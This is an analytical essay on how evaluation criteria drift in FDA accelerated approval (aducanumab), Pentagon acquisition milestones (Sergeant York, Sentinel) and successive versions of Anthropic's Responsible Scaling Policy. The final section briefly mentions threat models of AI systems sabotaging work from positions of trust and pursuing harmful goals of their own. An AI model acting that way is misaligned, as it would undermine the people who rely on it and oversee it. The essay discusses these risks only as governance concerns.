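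Accelerated approval, which dates from 1992, lets the FDA approve a drug for a serious disease based on its effect on a surrogate endpoint, a stand-in such as tumor shrinkage that doctors can measure years before they could show longer survival. The law requires that the surrogate be "reasonably likely to predict clinical benefit". The company can sell the drug after approval but must usually run another trial to confirm the benefit.

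Under this standard, the FDA needs substantial evidence that the drug changes the surrogate, and almost nobody disputed that aducanumab had it. The FDA must also judge whether that change is reasonably likely to help patients. The health department's Office of Inspector General (OIG) observed in *How FDA Used Its Accelerated Approval Pathway Raised Concerns* (HHS OIG, 2025) that neither federal law nor the FDA defines "reasonably likely". One official could therefore require a 30% chance of benefit and another 70%, and both could say they were applying the law.

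The switch replaced a measure of patients' functioning with a measure of plaque on a scan. It also postponed part of the proof until after the drug went on sale. Dunn's office and the Office of New Drugs proposed the switch, and Patrizia Cavazzoni, who ran the FDA's main drug center, supported it. Sylva Collins, the head of the biostatistics office, dissented, saying that the evidence did not justify approval of any type. The officials acted under section 506(c) of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, which had been available to them all along. The trial protocols had already included amyloid scans for some patients, but officials gave the scans a decisive role only after the primary outcome had produced conflicting results. This was drift, even if they had good scientific reasons for it.

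The drug's first label also covered everyone with Alzheimer's, although both trials had enrolled only people with early disease. According to the House committees' staff, the FDA recommended this wording, and Biogen accepted it despite internal doubts about the lack of evidence for later stages of the disease.

### The case for amyloid

On the day of approval, Dunn explained the decision to the committee's chairman in *Accelerated Approval of Aducanumab NDA for Alzheimer’s disease* (Dunn, 2021). He wrote that officials had discussed the accelerated route earlier in the drug's development, but that the committee's meeting had not directly covered that route because the meeting focused on clinical benefit. The committee's doubts about the conflicting trials had led the FDA back to the accelerated route, which exists for drugs whose benefit is still uncertain.

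FDA officials conceded in their written review that companies often try to rescue a failed trial by proposing a surrogate afterwards, and that this is usually inappropriate. They considered aducanumab different because EMERGE had found a clinical benefit, while such trials typically show little or no sign of one. They also had biological reasons to trust the surrogate. Amyloid plaques are part of the definition of Alzheimer's, and rare mutations that affect amyloid cause inherited forms of it. Aducanumab also reduced markers of tau, another protein involved in the disease.

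The officials then compared groups of patients across aducanumab's trials and found that groups that lost more amyloid generally declined less. The FDA's pharmacologists saw the same pattern when they added published results for six other antibodies, and the ones that barely lowered amyloid had all failed. Finally, patients and their families had told the agency that they would accept uncertainty in return for earlier access, and a confirmatory trial would settle whether the drug worked.

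The weak point is ENGAGE, whose high-dose patients lost about five-sixths as much amyloid as those in EMERGE but got no measurable clinical benefit. FDA officials treated that group as an exception to the pattern, but it was one of only two large groups that had received the high dose. Massie added that within the trials, patients who lost more amyloid did not convincingly do better. The pharmacologists answered that such comparisons mislead, because patients who respond strongly may differ in other ways. That is fair, but the same objection applies at least as much to comparisons between separate trials of different drugs.

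A later argument for the decision rests on lecanemab, another antibody that clears amyloid. Its developer, Eisai, reported the results of Clarity AD, a trial of about 1,800 patients, in 2022. Over 18 months, patients on lecanemab worsened by 0.45 points less on the same scale than patients on placebo (p < 0.001), and the FDA gave the drug full approval in 2023. The trial supports the FDA's prediction because it shows that a drug that removes amyloid can also slow decline.

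Lecanemab's result doesn't show that the amount of amyloid removed reliably predicts benefit. Roche's antibody gantenerumab lowered amyloid by roughly as much as lecanemab in two large trials, also reported in 2022, but neither found a significant slowing of decline. Lecanemab's result also came from a full clinical trial with a clinical primary outcome, which is what the advisers had wanted for aducanumab. The result arrived more than a year after aducanumab's approval, so it can make the FDA's guess look better without strengthening the evidence the agency had in June 2021.

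### What the inquiries found

The FDA's internal review, dated eight days before the approval, concluded that the agency's contacts with Biogen before the application were appropriate but "exceeded the norm in some respects". It also found that a joint briefing document was the wrong choice when FDA offices disagreed so strongly. The House committees' staff were harsher, criticizing the poor records, the joint document and the switch to accelerated approval after three weeks of review, compared with nine months on the ordinary route. In its reply, which HealthDay quoted in *Congressional Report Slams FDA, Drugmaker Over Approval of Alzheimer's Drug Aduhelm*, Biogen pointed to the internal review's more favorable finding. Biogen had a great deal to gain from approval, having estimated peak sales of $18 billion a year, but none of these findings shows that it obtained the approval improperly.

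To see whether other drugs had followed the same path, HHS OIG examined 24 accelerated approvals and had concerns about three, including aducanumab. The FDA approved all three despite objections from its own reviewers, its advisers or both. For aducanumab and eteplirsen, a muscular dystrophy drug, it considered analyses that were not in the company's original plan. Investigators chose ten of the 24 drugs after interviewees raised concerns about them, so three in 24 is not an estimate of how common such cases are. They didn't judge whether any of the approvals was correct.

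Congress changed the law in December 2022 to let the FDA require that a confirmatory trial be under way before it grants accelerated approval, and to let it withdraw such approvals faster. The law also created an internal council to keep the FDA's use of accelerated approval consistent. HHS OIG recommended that the FDA specify which applications must go to this council. The agency declined, but agreed to keep better records of meetings.

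By then aducanumab had largely failed commercially. Biogen had set the price at $56,000 a year and halved it within months, and European regulators had recommended against approval. AJMC (2025) reported that Biogen withdrew the drug in January 2024. Biogen ended the confirmatory trial at the same time, so that trial will not show whether aducanumab helps patients.

### Independence and advice without a veto

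The FDA was legally independent of Biogen throughout, and its own officials changed the criterion. But regulators can lose some distance from a product without having a financial stake in it. Dunn's staff had spent a year helping to interpret the trials, for a disease with few treatments, and then had to judge the case for approval they had helped to build. They might have reached the same view without the working group, so the episode doesn't prove that collaboration biased them, but it does show why an outsider would have trouble ruling that out.

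Public Citizen proposed a firewall, under which staff who advise a company before it applies would not review the application. This would exclude some of the people who know the data best, and it would be hard for an agency short of experts. A narrower remedy would let the same staff analyze the data but require someone else to approve any change of criterion. Massie and Collins were independent enough to object in writing, but neither had the power to stop the approval.

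The advisory committee had the same limitation. The FDA says in its guidance only that it "seriously considers" the committee's advice. Members could question Biogen in public and put their objections on record, and several resigned after the approval. But the FDA sets the agenda and writes the questions, although the chair can suggest others. Once officials moved to a criterion the committee had not voted on, they could approve the drug without formally contradicting its vote, even though most members had said they doubted that clearing amyloid helped patients. Requiring the FDA to go back to the committee whenever the criterion changed would have closed this gap without giving members a veto.

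Medicare, the public insurer for older Americans, did have the power to limit the drug's use. Biogen had expected Medicare to cover more than 85% of the target patients. In April 2022 Medicare decided to cover aducanumab only for patients in clinical trials.

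## Defense milestone reviews: criteria set by the buyer

Medicare could restrict aducanumab because it would have paid for most of the drug's use. The US Department of Defense has similar power over almost every weapon it develops, since it is usually the main customer and often the only one. It also writes the criteria, runs the tests and decides whether a program continues. Congress has spent decades pushing these jobs into separate offices, but those offices are all part of the department that wants the weapon.

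### Three milestones and the offices behind them

The Congressional Research Service's *DOD Cost Overruns and The Nunn-McCurdy Act* (2025) describes three checkpoints for the largest defense programs. Milestone A lets a program start maturing its technologies. Milestone B lets it begin full engineering development, in which the contractor completes the design and builds versions for testing. Milestone C allows production, at first in small batches. An official called the milestone decision authority approves each step. For the most expensive or most complex programs, this is typically the under secretary of defense for acquisition and sustainment. For many others, it is the acquisition chief of the Army, Navy or Air Force.

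The service that will use a weapon writes the performance requirements for it. Each important requirement has a minimum value, which the Pentagon calls the "threshold", and a desired value, called the "objective". Suppose a new missile must fly at least 400 km and should ideally fly 500 km. A missile that flies 430 km passes, and the program manager can give up the last 70 km to save money or time. One that flies 390 km fails unless the officers responsible for the requirement lower the minimum.

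When the program formally starts, the department records its planned cost, schedule and performance in a program baseline. The program's staff estimate the cost, and the Office of Cost Assessment and Program Evaluation, which reports to the secretary of defense, makes an independent estimate. These estimates can differ widely. The *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026) from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, describes a $1.9 billion disagreement over the production cost of a nuclear cruise missile. The missile's managers have now accepted the higher, independent estimate as the basis for their 2027 budget request.

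In 2006 Congress added a technical criterion to Milestone B. The decision authority had to certify that the technology had worked in a relevant environment, or grant a waiver on national security grounds and explain the waiver to Congress.

In the last big test, called operational testing, ordinary troops use the weapon in conditions that resemble combat. Each service runs its own tests, but since 1983 a separate office under the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation has overseen them for major programs. The director approves the test plans in advance and reports the results to the secretary of defense and to Congress. The contractor's employees can help run the tests only in jobs they would also do in wartime. Full-rate production cannot begin until the director has reported, but it can go ahead even if the report is unfavorable, because the director has no power to stop a program.

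| Question | Who answers it |
|---|---|
| What must the weapon do? | The service that will use it, reviewed until 2025 by a council of senior officers from all the services |
| What will it cost? | The program's staff, and separately the independent cost office |
| Does it work in realistic conditions? | The service's testers, overseen by the operational testing office |
| Does it go ahead? | The milestone decision authority |
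| Is there money for it? | Congress |

Only Congress is outside the department.

### The Sergeant York gun

The testing office's first big case was the Sergeant York, an anti-aircraft gun meant to protect Army tanks from Soviet helicopters and jets. To save time, the Army combined existing parts: two 40 mm guns, an old tank chassis and a radar adapted from a fighter plane. In 1981 it chose Ford Aerospace to build the gun and planned to buy 618 of them for more than $4 billion. It ordered the first production models in 1982, before realistic testing was complete.

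The early guns were unreliable, and in 1984 Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger held back money for the next batch until the Army did more testing. In 1985 the Army staged mock battles in California and fired at target drones in New Mexico while the new testing office watched.

Representative Denny Smith, a longtime critic of the Sergeant York gun, objected that range officers had blown up drones by remote control during the tests after the gun failed to bring them down. The Army replied that the gun had already damaged those drones and that the officers had destroyed them for safety. The testing office's director, Jack Krings, concluded that the Sergeant York was better than the gun it would replace, but did not adequately protect the troops in the mock battles and broke down too often.

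These findings are compatible because the result depended on the criterion. The gun passed if it only had to improve on the Army's existing weapon, but failed if it had to protect the tanks. The requirement was also out of date. The gun could reach about 4 km, while newer Soviet helicopters were expected to fire missiles from about 6 km, so a gun that met its specification could still have lost to them.

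Weinberger cancelled the program in August 1985, after the department had spent about $1.8 billion. He said further improvements would be marginal and not worth their cost. Krings could not cancel it himself, but his report was hard to ignore because it was also going to Congress, where the gun already had opponents. It also helped that Weinberger, as defense secretary, could overrule the Army, since an official whose own service had chosen the gun might have found reasons to keep fixing it.

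### Nunn-McCurdy and the original baseline

Cost is the only criterion for which Congress itself set the numbers. The Nunn-McCurdy Act of 1982 applies to a program's unit cost, which in its broadest form is all spending on development, procurement and construction divided by the number of weapons. A rise of 15% above the current baseline or 30% above the original one is a "significant" breach, which the department must report to Congress. A rise of 25% above the current baseline or 50% above the original is a "critical" breach.

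The tests against the original baseline date from the defense act for fiscal year 2006. Until then, the department could avoid a breach by updating the baseline, as the Congressional Research Service's *The Nunn-McCurdy Act* (2016) explains. Suppose a missile has an original unit cost of $100 million, the department resets the baseline to $140 million, and a new estimate puts the cost at $160 million. That is 14% above the current baseline and below the 15% trigger, so under the old rule the department would not have had to notify Congress. But it is 60% above the original baseline, which is a critical breach under the new rule. When the new rule took effect, 11 programs that had not been in breach were found to have significant breaches.

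The original baseline can change too, but only after a critical breach. If the department keeps the missile and sets both baselines at $160 million, the next critical breach comes at $200 million, twice the first price. The law therefore makes the criterion harder to reset but still allows it.

After a critical breach, the program must end unless the secretary certifies, among other things, that the weapon is essential to national security, that the independent cost office finds the new estimate reasonable, and that the program is a higher priority than the programs that will lose funding to pay for it. If the program continues, the department must restructure it and normally withdraw its last milestone approval, so the program has to pass that review again.

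In practice the secretary usually certifies the program. The Congressional Research Service counted 24 critical breaches from 2007 through 2015 and named three programs from that period that the department cancelled after a breach. *Amend Nunn-McCurdy Act to Improve Defense Acquisition Oversight*, from the watchdog group POGO, concludes that the mechanism isn't working. Whether that is right depends on the mechanism's purpose. Its sponsors wanted to embarrass the Pentagon into controlling costs, and breaches did become rarer, falling from about 5.7 a year in the 13 years from 1997 to 2.4 a year in the decade from 2012. But tighter budgets and fewer new programs may explain much of the fall, and few analysts credit the law.

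A numerical trigger can also produce the wrong result. The department once halved its order for a small bomb because it needed fewer of them. The price of each bomb fell from $24,000 to $23,000, but spreading the fixed costs over half as many bombs raised the total cost per bomb enough to breach the threshold. By contrast, the manager of a Marine Corps helicopter program reportedly cut a planned purchase from 105 aircraft to 58 to stay under the critical threshold. Congress partly fixed the first problem in 2011 by letting programs keep their milestone approval if a change in quantity had caused the breach.

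The warning also often comes late. Of the 37 breaches of both kinds from 2007 through 2015, 20 occurred during production, after most of the development money had been spent.

### Sentinel: a milestone withdrawn

Sentinel, the Air Force's replacement for the 1970s-era Minuteman III nuclear missile, passed Milestone B in September 2020. In January 2024 the Air Force reported a critical cost breach, and by July a Defense Department review had estimated the total cost at $140.9 billion, 81% above the original $77.7 billion. The department certified the program as essential and let it continue, but rescinded its Milestone B approval and the associated baselines, according to GAO's *Intercontinental Ballistic Missile Modernization Faces Critical Risks and Opportunities* (2026).

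The old Sentinel plan assumed that builders could refurbish 450 silos from the early 1960s. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Sentinel ICBM to Have First Launch in 2027* reports that officials decided during the restructuring that building new silos would be faster. The Air Force was still working out the consequences in October 2026, when Hadley's *Air Force May Buy Land for 120 New Sentinel ICBM Silos* (2026) described possible land purchases.

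After the program lost its approval, engineers kept developing the missile and built a full-scale prototype silo, while the department prepared a second attempt at Milestone B. Some of the measures of progress changed in the meantime. In 2025 the program planned its first flight for March 2028, from a silo. It now plans to launch the first five flights from a pad above ground, beginning in 2027, and to make the first silo launch in the third quarter of fiscal year 2030. The "first flight" is now planned for several months or more earlier, but it no longer tests a launch from a silo, which has slipped by about two years.

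The Air Force has a fair argument for this change, because simpler flights will reveal problems sooner. It acted openly and before any flight had failed. But anyone who judges the schedule by the date of first flight will now think it has improved. The program also shortened its list of critical technologies from 18 to 15, and GAO rates four of the 15 as mature. Officials said they removed large engineering tasks so that the list would cover technologies that still need maturing.

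General Dale White, who manages Sentinel and other critical weapons, says "we certainly have not lowered the bar" and still treats $140.9 billion as a cap, according to SOFX's *Air Force sets early 2030s target for Sentinel ICBM after program restructure*. In February, officials told Defense One that GAO's concerns were out of date (*Cost estimate for new Sentinel ICBM plan won’t arrive until year’s end*, 2026). But GAO's July assessment found that programmers had written only about 18% of the software and that several missile components had shown problems in ground tests.

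The cost estimate has been delayed. White told senators in April that it would be complete in the summer (Salem, 2026, *Sentinel cost estimate to be provided this summer*), but in September Aviation Week's *USAF Sentinel Design Matures And Tests Continue Ahead Of Key Decision* reported that the figures were not ready. On December 5, *As Clock Ticks Down on 2026, Sentinel EMD Re-Certification Near, Official Says* (Wolfe, 2026) reported that the new approval was close, but the department had not yet given it.

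If the new baseline is about $141 billion and the number of missiles stays the same, the next critical breach will come at about $176 billion, more than twice the 2020 estimate. A buyer has the least power to refuse a program when it believes it has no alternative. The department could never very credibly threaten to cancel Sentinel, because it regards land-based missiles as indispensable and the Minuteman is wearing out.

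### Passing without the knowledge

GAO has argued for years that programs commit to a design before they know whether its technology works. Its July 2026 assessment covers 104 programs that are together expected to cost more than $2.4 trillion. The major programs now take just over 12 years on average to deliver a first usable version, excluding six with no current delivery date.

Congress created a faster route, called the middle tier of acquisition, for weapons that the department can prototype or field within five years. Programs on this route skip the usual milestones and are exempt from Nunn-McCurdy. GAO rates technology on a scale from 1 to 9, where 7 means a prototype has worked in realistic conditions. Of 40 programs that took this route between 2018 and 2025, 18 began with critical technologies at level 6 or lower, some at 3 or 4. Eleven programs began without identifying their critical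 technologies. One of them, an Army combat vehicle, identified them seven years later and found that several were immature. By contrast, the F-15EX fighter started at level 7 or higher and reached full production within five years.

The comparison slightly overstates the benefit of starting with mature technology. The F-15EX is a new version of a jet from the 1970s, whereas many of the slow programs are attempting something new, such as hypersonic missiles, and might have been late even if they had started with mature technology. Level 7 is GAO's standard, taken from the practice of leading companies. The department's own policy requires only enough maturity to finish within five years, and most of these programs didn't fail that requirement because it was too vague. In July the department accepted GAO's recommendation to require mature technologies at the start or to develop the immature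 ones separately.

A 2017 RAND study, which the Congressional Research Service cites, found that Air Force programs with extreme cost growth had typically received Milestone B approval too early.

Individual programs show how a checkpoint can lose its force without anyone rewriting it:

- The Air Force planned to approve initial production of its T-7A training jet in April 2026, although most of the development tests will run until April 2028. It did not expect to finish qualifying the escape system before the decision.
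- A hypersonic cruise missile program cut its planned flight tests from seven to five to stay on schedule, and the Air Force plans to start buying more missiles before the tests have demonstrated everything the weapon should do.
- An upgrade to the F-22 fighter's sensors did not have enough flight-test data to meet the requirements for a production decision. The Air Force moved it to the fast route's fielding track instead, and used that to order hardware for 30 sets while testing continued.

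In the F-22 case, officials chose a route on which the criterion did not apply, rather than meeting or waiving it. They told GAO that the need was urgent and that they accepted the risk. That judgement may well be right, but a formal waiver would have recorded it as an exception.

The department does sometimes stop programs. GAO lists three that the department has ended, sharply cut or moved to cancel: a light tank, a frigate and the ground control system for GPS satellites. The ground control system had been in development for over 13 years and had cost more than $7 billion before the Air Force's acquisition chief recommended cancelling it in late 2025.

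### Faster rules and a smaller testing office

In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the operational testing office to shrink to 30 civilians, 15 military staff and one leader. The order cut about half the office's staff, which had numbered 94 according to Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025). Hegseth's memo, the Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025), says an internal review found redundant work that the law did not require and that slowed weapons delivery. He estimated the cuts would save more than $300 million a year.

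The services already run their own operational tests, so the claim of redundancy has some merit, but Congress created the office because it did not trust them to judge weapons they had chosen themselves. In an October 2025 letter, Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Donald Norcross called the cuts "dangerous," as Bloomberg Government's *Hegseth Pressed by Democrats Over Cuts to Pentagon Test Office* (2025) reported. The office's legal duties remain, so about half as many people must now approve the test plans and write the reports. In August 2026 Senator Warren's office (2026) pressed a related point, that the law also requires an unclassified report whenever the director sends Congress a restricted one. The office cannot stop a program, so its influence depends heavily on who can read its findings.

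The department also ended its requirements process, the Joint Capabilities Integration and Development System, in 2025. Under that process, a council of senior officers from all the services reviewed what each service asked for. Now the services approve most of their own requirements, and the council concentrates on ranking the military problems the services share.

Supporters say the old process took years and produced requirements that were already out of date. GAO agrees with much of this diagnosis. It criticizes the department for measuring weapons against requirements fixed before design begins, and it recommends following leading companies, which revise requirements as they learn what a product can do. Drug trials take nearly the opposite approach, with the sponsor and the FDA agreeing on the criteria before the results are in. Each approach suits its purpose, since a drug trial has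 to convince a skeptical outsider, while a buyer wants the most useful product it can get. With the range requirement fixed at 4 km, the Army could have received a gun that met it and still lost its tanks.

Letting a program revise its requirements after a good test risks letting it revise them after a bad one too. In GAO's version, users try each iteration and managers repeatedly ask whether the results justify further investment, so someone can still stop the program. Without the joint council, fewer of the people who could stop it come from outside the service that wants the weapon.

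In November 2025 the department followed with its Acquisition Transformation Strategy. The department plans to manage weapons in groups rather than one by one, replace the formal comparison of alternatives that used to precede a program, and adapt test plans to the size and type of each program. Hegseth argued that an imperfect weapon delivered soon is worth more to troops than a perfect one that never arrives. The strategy loosens some requirements, but it also calls for plans to mature the technology in programs on the fast route. GAO supports the aim of speed but notes that the department struggled to carry out earlier reforms with the same aim. The 2025 changes are too recent to have produced a finished weapon by which to judge them.

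### Why AI developers face no such buyer

A service wants its new equipment and officials have careers invested in it, but the Pentagon also has reasons to reject a bad weapon, because its own troops have to use it and its own budget pays for the failures. The Pentagon also pays in stages, so a contractor that fails a milestone can lose the money for the next one. Weinberger ended the Sergeant York by halting purchases, which required no new law or court order.

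An AI developer raises money from investors and trains its model before most customers see it. No single buyer has to approve the design, and if one refuses the finished model, the developer can still sell it to others. A government department can write safety criteria into its own contract, but those criteria bind the developer only in that sale, unless the developer chooses to apply them more widely.

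Another difference is that defense requirements mostly test whether a weapon does enough for its price, which a buyer has every reason to check. Criteria for dangerous capabilities are meant to rule out models that do too much, and a customer may be perfectly happy with such a model. In the water-utility example, the people who would lose their water are not parties to the sale and have no payment to withhold.

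## Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy: criteria a developer sets and revises

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, had no buyer in a position to impose limits on it, so it wrote its own. Its Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023 was the first safety framework from a frontier AI developer. Eleven other companies have since adopted similar frameworks, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund of the Centre for the Governance of AI. Anthropic has revised the policy eight times and publishes a list of changes with each version, so outsiders can compare many of the changes with what the company was testing at the time.

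### The design of September 2023

The policy was a set of if-then commitments. If a model reached a capability threshold, such as the ability to give real help to someone building a biological weapon, it needed a matching set of safeguards, called an AI Safety Level (ASL). ASL-2 covered the models of the time. ASL-3 required stronger protection against misuse and against theft of the model's weights, the numbers needed to run a copy. Anthropic left ASL-4 and higher levels largely undefined until it knew more about the models that would need them.

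Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) was the last version designed around stopping if safeguards weren't ready. It described a public commitment "not to train or deploy" potentially catastrophic models without safeguards that kept risks "below acceptable levels", though Anthropic never put a number on "acceptable". If the company lacked those safeguards, it could first try interim measures of equal strength, such as switching to a weaker model for dangerous subjects. If those failed, it would withdraw the model or delete its weights, and it would pause training on any equally capable model until its security was strong enough.

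Williams and Freund explain that version 1.0 also made an exception to the promise, letting Anthropic loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", for example if a reckless bad actor were close to causing a global catastrophe. Version 2.0 widened the exception to cover any rival about to pass one of the thresholds without equivalent safeguards.

Anthropic's own staff run most of the tests. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, an employee who oversees the policy, decide whether a model goes ahead. They also propose changes to the policy. Under the current version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the board of directors approves those changes in consultation with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of trustees who have no financial stake in the company and choose some of its directors.

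| Version | Main change to the criteria | Effect | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0, October 2024 | Full tests at least every six months instead of three; no prespecified tests | Mostly looser | After a late round of tests |
| 2.1, March 2025 | New thresholds; no promise to define the next level's tests in advance | Mixed | Seven weeks before the first ASL-3 model |
| 2.2, May 14, 2025 | Security standard excludes more insiders | Looser | Eight days before the first ASL-3 model |
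| 3.0, February 2026 | No general promise to pause; lower research threshold removed | Looser | Two weeks after a close call on that threshold |
| 3.1, April 2026 | Research threshold clarified | Rules out a stricter reading | During the first months of version 3 |
| 3.2, April 2026 | More powers for the Trust | More oversight | No threshold affected |
| 3.3, May 2026 | Threshold for novel weapons redefined | Narrower | Around the assessment of Claude Opus 4.8 |
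| 3.4, July 2026 | Research threshold redefined again | Narrower | One week before the cut-off date of the next risk report |

### Missed rules and looser rules

Version 1.0 required a full round of tests every three months, or sooner if a model improved as much as it would with four times the computing power. When it published version 2.0, Anthropic disclosed that it had broken or bent its own rules in four ways:

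- It finished its latest round of tests three days late.
- It replaced the tasks that the policy specified for testing autonomy.
- Some tests lacked basic techniques for getting a model's best performance, such as letting it reason step by step.
- In one subject, the tests were not designed to show that the model would stay below the threshold even after a sixfold scale-up, the safety margin in the old policy.

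Anthropic judged that none of these shortfalls had made its models much more dangerous, and it had no obligation to tell anyone about them. But the new version of the policy relaxed three of the four rules by extending the interval to six months, letting staff change the tests, and replacing the sixfold margin with informal estimates. Anthropic responded to the third shortfall by improving its tracking.

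Anthropic argued that the three-month deadline had forced teams to rush tests rather than improve them, which is plausible. But three days is a small overrun, and the company could have kept the deadline and let someone outside the testing team grant short extensions. Under such a waiver, the next round would still have been due in three months.

The loss of prespecified tests mattered more. Anthropic had found it impractical for the board to approve tests in advance because the best ones changed so often. Fixed tests could also miss new dangers, or fail a model that was far below the real threshold. Staff would now write a case that the model was far enough below each threshold, using whatever evidence seemed strongest. If they couldn't make the case, the company would act as though the model had crossed that threshold. This put the burden of proof on the developer, but it also gave it some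 of the freedom a drug sponsor has when it chooses a trial's primary outcome late.

Commenters argued about this under *Anthropic's updated Responsible Scaling Policy*, a post on the forum LessWrong. One objected that the decision now belonged to a chief executive who was "hugely incentivized to decide to deploy models". Another replied that the old policy had not specified any test in full detail either, and that the chief executive only approved or rejected a written case. The second commenter is right that version 1.0 had specified less than critics remembered, but the conflict of interest remains because the chief executive still judges whether the case is good enough.

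Under version 1.0, a model that could copy itself and survive on its own would have triggered stronger safeguards. In version 2.0, Anthropic also decided that this ability, at the level it had first considered, didn't require ASL-3 safeguards and should lead to further testing instead. The new version added a threshold for models that could significantly speed up AI research.

### The first model to need ASL-3

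In version 2.1, published in March 2025, Anthropic dropped its promise to define the tests for each safety level before it developed models at the level below. It explained that dangerous abilities don't arrive in neat groups. Seven weeks later, on May 22, it released Claude Opus 4, its first model with ASL-3 safeguards.

Version 2.2 took effect eight days before that release and changed one footnote. Previously, the ASL-3 security standard had to stop all thieves except "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders." The new footnote excluded every insider working for a foreign state and every "sophisticated" insider, which meant anyone who had, or could request, access to the systems that process model weights. Basic controls on other employees remained.

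Anthropic reasoned that ASL-3 guards against large numbers of people making weapons with an unguarded model. It thought this was more likely to happen through a jailbreak, a trick that gets a model past its safeguards, than through theft, and that few employees could steal the weights anyway. But one employee who stole the weights and posted them online would give large numbers of people an unguarded model.

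Anthropic must have known by May 14 which model would need the standard, so the change was drift, although Anthropic may have been right that the risk was small. Its explanation also doesn't make clear whether its security would have met the old wording. If Anthropic was confident that it would have passed, it could have kept the old footnote for Opus 4 and changed it afterwards.

The policy did lead Anthropic to apply the safeguards to Opus 4 that month. The company could not tell whether the model had crossed the weapons threshold, and the policy's burden of proof required the safeguards in that case. To meet the standard, Anthropic had developed classifiers, separate models that screen questions and answers for content about chemical and biological weapons. Announcing version 3.0, Anthropic (2026) credited the policy with forcing this work and noted that some other companies had since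 built similar classifiers. OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published broadly similar frameworks within months of the policy's first version. Lawmakers in California, New York and the European Union later required developers to publish such frameworks.

### Why a lone developer dropped its promise to pause

On February 24, 2026, Anthropic replaced the whole policy with Version 3.0, which lists what the company plans to do whatever its rivals do and, separately, what it thinks the whole industry should do. The company's own plans include keeping the ASL-3 protections. Two requirements now appear only as recommendations for the industry. One is security strong enough to stop a hostile state from stealing the weights, which the old policy would have required at higher thresholds. The other is a "strong argument" that a very capable model won't cause a catastrophe. Anthropic says of the industry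 recommendations that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

Its main argument is that if one developer pauses alone to lower the risk, the pause could raise it instead. The danger to society depends on all developers' models combined. If one developer stops to build safeguards and the others carry on, the least careful companies set the pace, and the developer that stopped loses its ability to do safety research on the best models and to influence anyone else. Anthropic admits that this situation has not yet arisen but considers it likely enough to plan for.

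The company gave three further reasons:

- Its thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the tests didn't show that the risk was high. It supported a long laboratory trial to find out. The results were unclear, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished.
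- Governments had moved slowly, and US policy had shifted towards competitiveness.
- Some of the higher safeguards might be impossible for one company. The research organization RAND had described its strictest security level, meant to stop the most capable states, as "currently not possible".

Anthropic said it had rejected the option of defining the higher safety levels so weakly that it was sure to comply, because that would go against the policy's purpose.

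Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, defended it in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He had been pushing for the change for about a year, and wrote that neither high risk from current models nor a sudden loss of hope in regulation had prompted it. He thought some of the old requirements were distorting the company's safety work. Williams and Freund describe one possible distortion. The company has a reason not to declare that a model has crossed a threshold if doing so triggers a ruinous pause.

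Williams and Freund disliked the change at first. They thought it made Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, because breaking a public promise to pause would have caused a scandal, whereas publishing a report that admits high risk would not. They thought a pause could also have persuaded governments that the danger was real. They worried that other companies would weaken their own frameworks without adding anything in return. They also said some people had lost trust in Anthropic, which had let the public believe the promise was firmer than its footnote allowed.

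They became more positive after comparing the alternatives. Anthropic could keep the promise and fall behind, or keep it and use the exception, which would give it a reason to understate how much risk its models added. Openly dropping the promise seemed better than either option. But they argued that Anthropic could have offered more on its own, such as a minimum budget for its safety goals or a board vote before releasing models above some level of ability. They also said that a company that believes only regulation can solve the problem should push harder for it.

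The argument about rivals is serious, but it will always appeal to a company that wants to release a model. It rests on the company's own forecast of how competitors would behave, and the company benefits if that forecast is gloomy. Anthropic also concluded more from the argument than it supports. If developers can't bind themselves while others race ahead, somebody else has to bind all of them. Anthropic accepts this in the policy, writing that outside bodies should probably decide which developers must make a case for safety and whether that case is adequate.

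Two commitments to delay remain, and both depend on competitors. If Anthropic has clear evidence that no rival will soon build a "highly capable" model, it will hold back its own until it can show that catastrophic risk is contained. It will also delay if it can't yet show this but has strong evidence that every rival with such a model can. The first condition may never apply, because it requires a company in a close race to be sure that it is far ahead.

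The rewrite also dropped radiological and nuclear weapons from the list of dangers and added sabotage by AI systems that hold positions of trust. It removed cyberattacks too, which had never had a threshold. Version 2.2 had listed them only for "ongoing assessment", with a threshold to follow if the evidence justified one. Williams and Freund found no explanation for the removals and guessed that Anthropic no longer thought these dangers likely to be catastrophic.

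### One research threshold, defined four times

The criterion for AI research has been the hardest to keep stable. Version 2.2 had two research thresholds. A model reached the lower one, AI R&D-4, if it could do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic, and the higher one, AI R&D-5, if it could dramatically accelerate progress. For a while, staff could rule out both with a simpler test of software tasks that take an expert two to eight hours.

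On February 10, 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the AI R&D-4 threshold. It conceded that ruling out a crossing was getting harder and depended on assessments "more subjective than we would like". Two weeks later, version 3.0 of the policy removed that threshold and kept only the one at the level of AI R&D-5, which a model would reach if it could compress two years of progress at the 2018–2024 rate into one year.

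Karnofsky had been lobbying for a year, so the rewrite was under way before anyone had results for Opus 4.6, though the timing looks bad. It was also fairly easy to meet the requirements for crossing the old threshold. They were ASL-3 security, which Anthropic already had, and a written case that the model's own goals would not lead it to do serious harm. Anthropic had promised during the previous release to write sabotage reports for its most capable models, and these addressed similar questions. The bigger problem is that Anthropic replaced a criterion it found hard to measure with one that was higher and no easier to measure.

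In April, version 3.1 settled an ambiguity that readers had noticed by specifying that "doubling" meant doubling the rate of progress. Doubling researchers' productivity would not be enough. Anthropic called this a minor clarification in its update notes, while its changelog mentions "some substantive changes".

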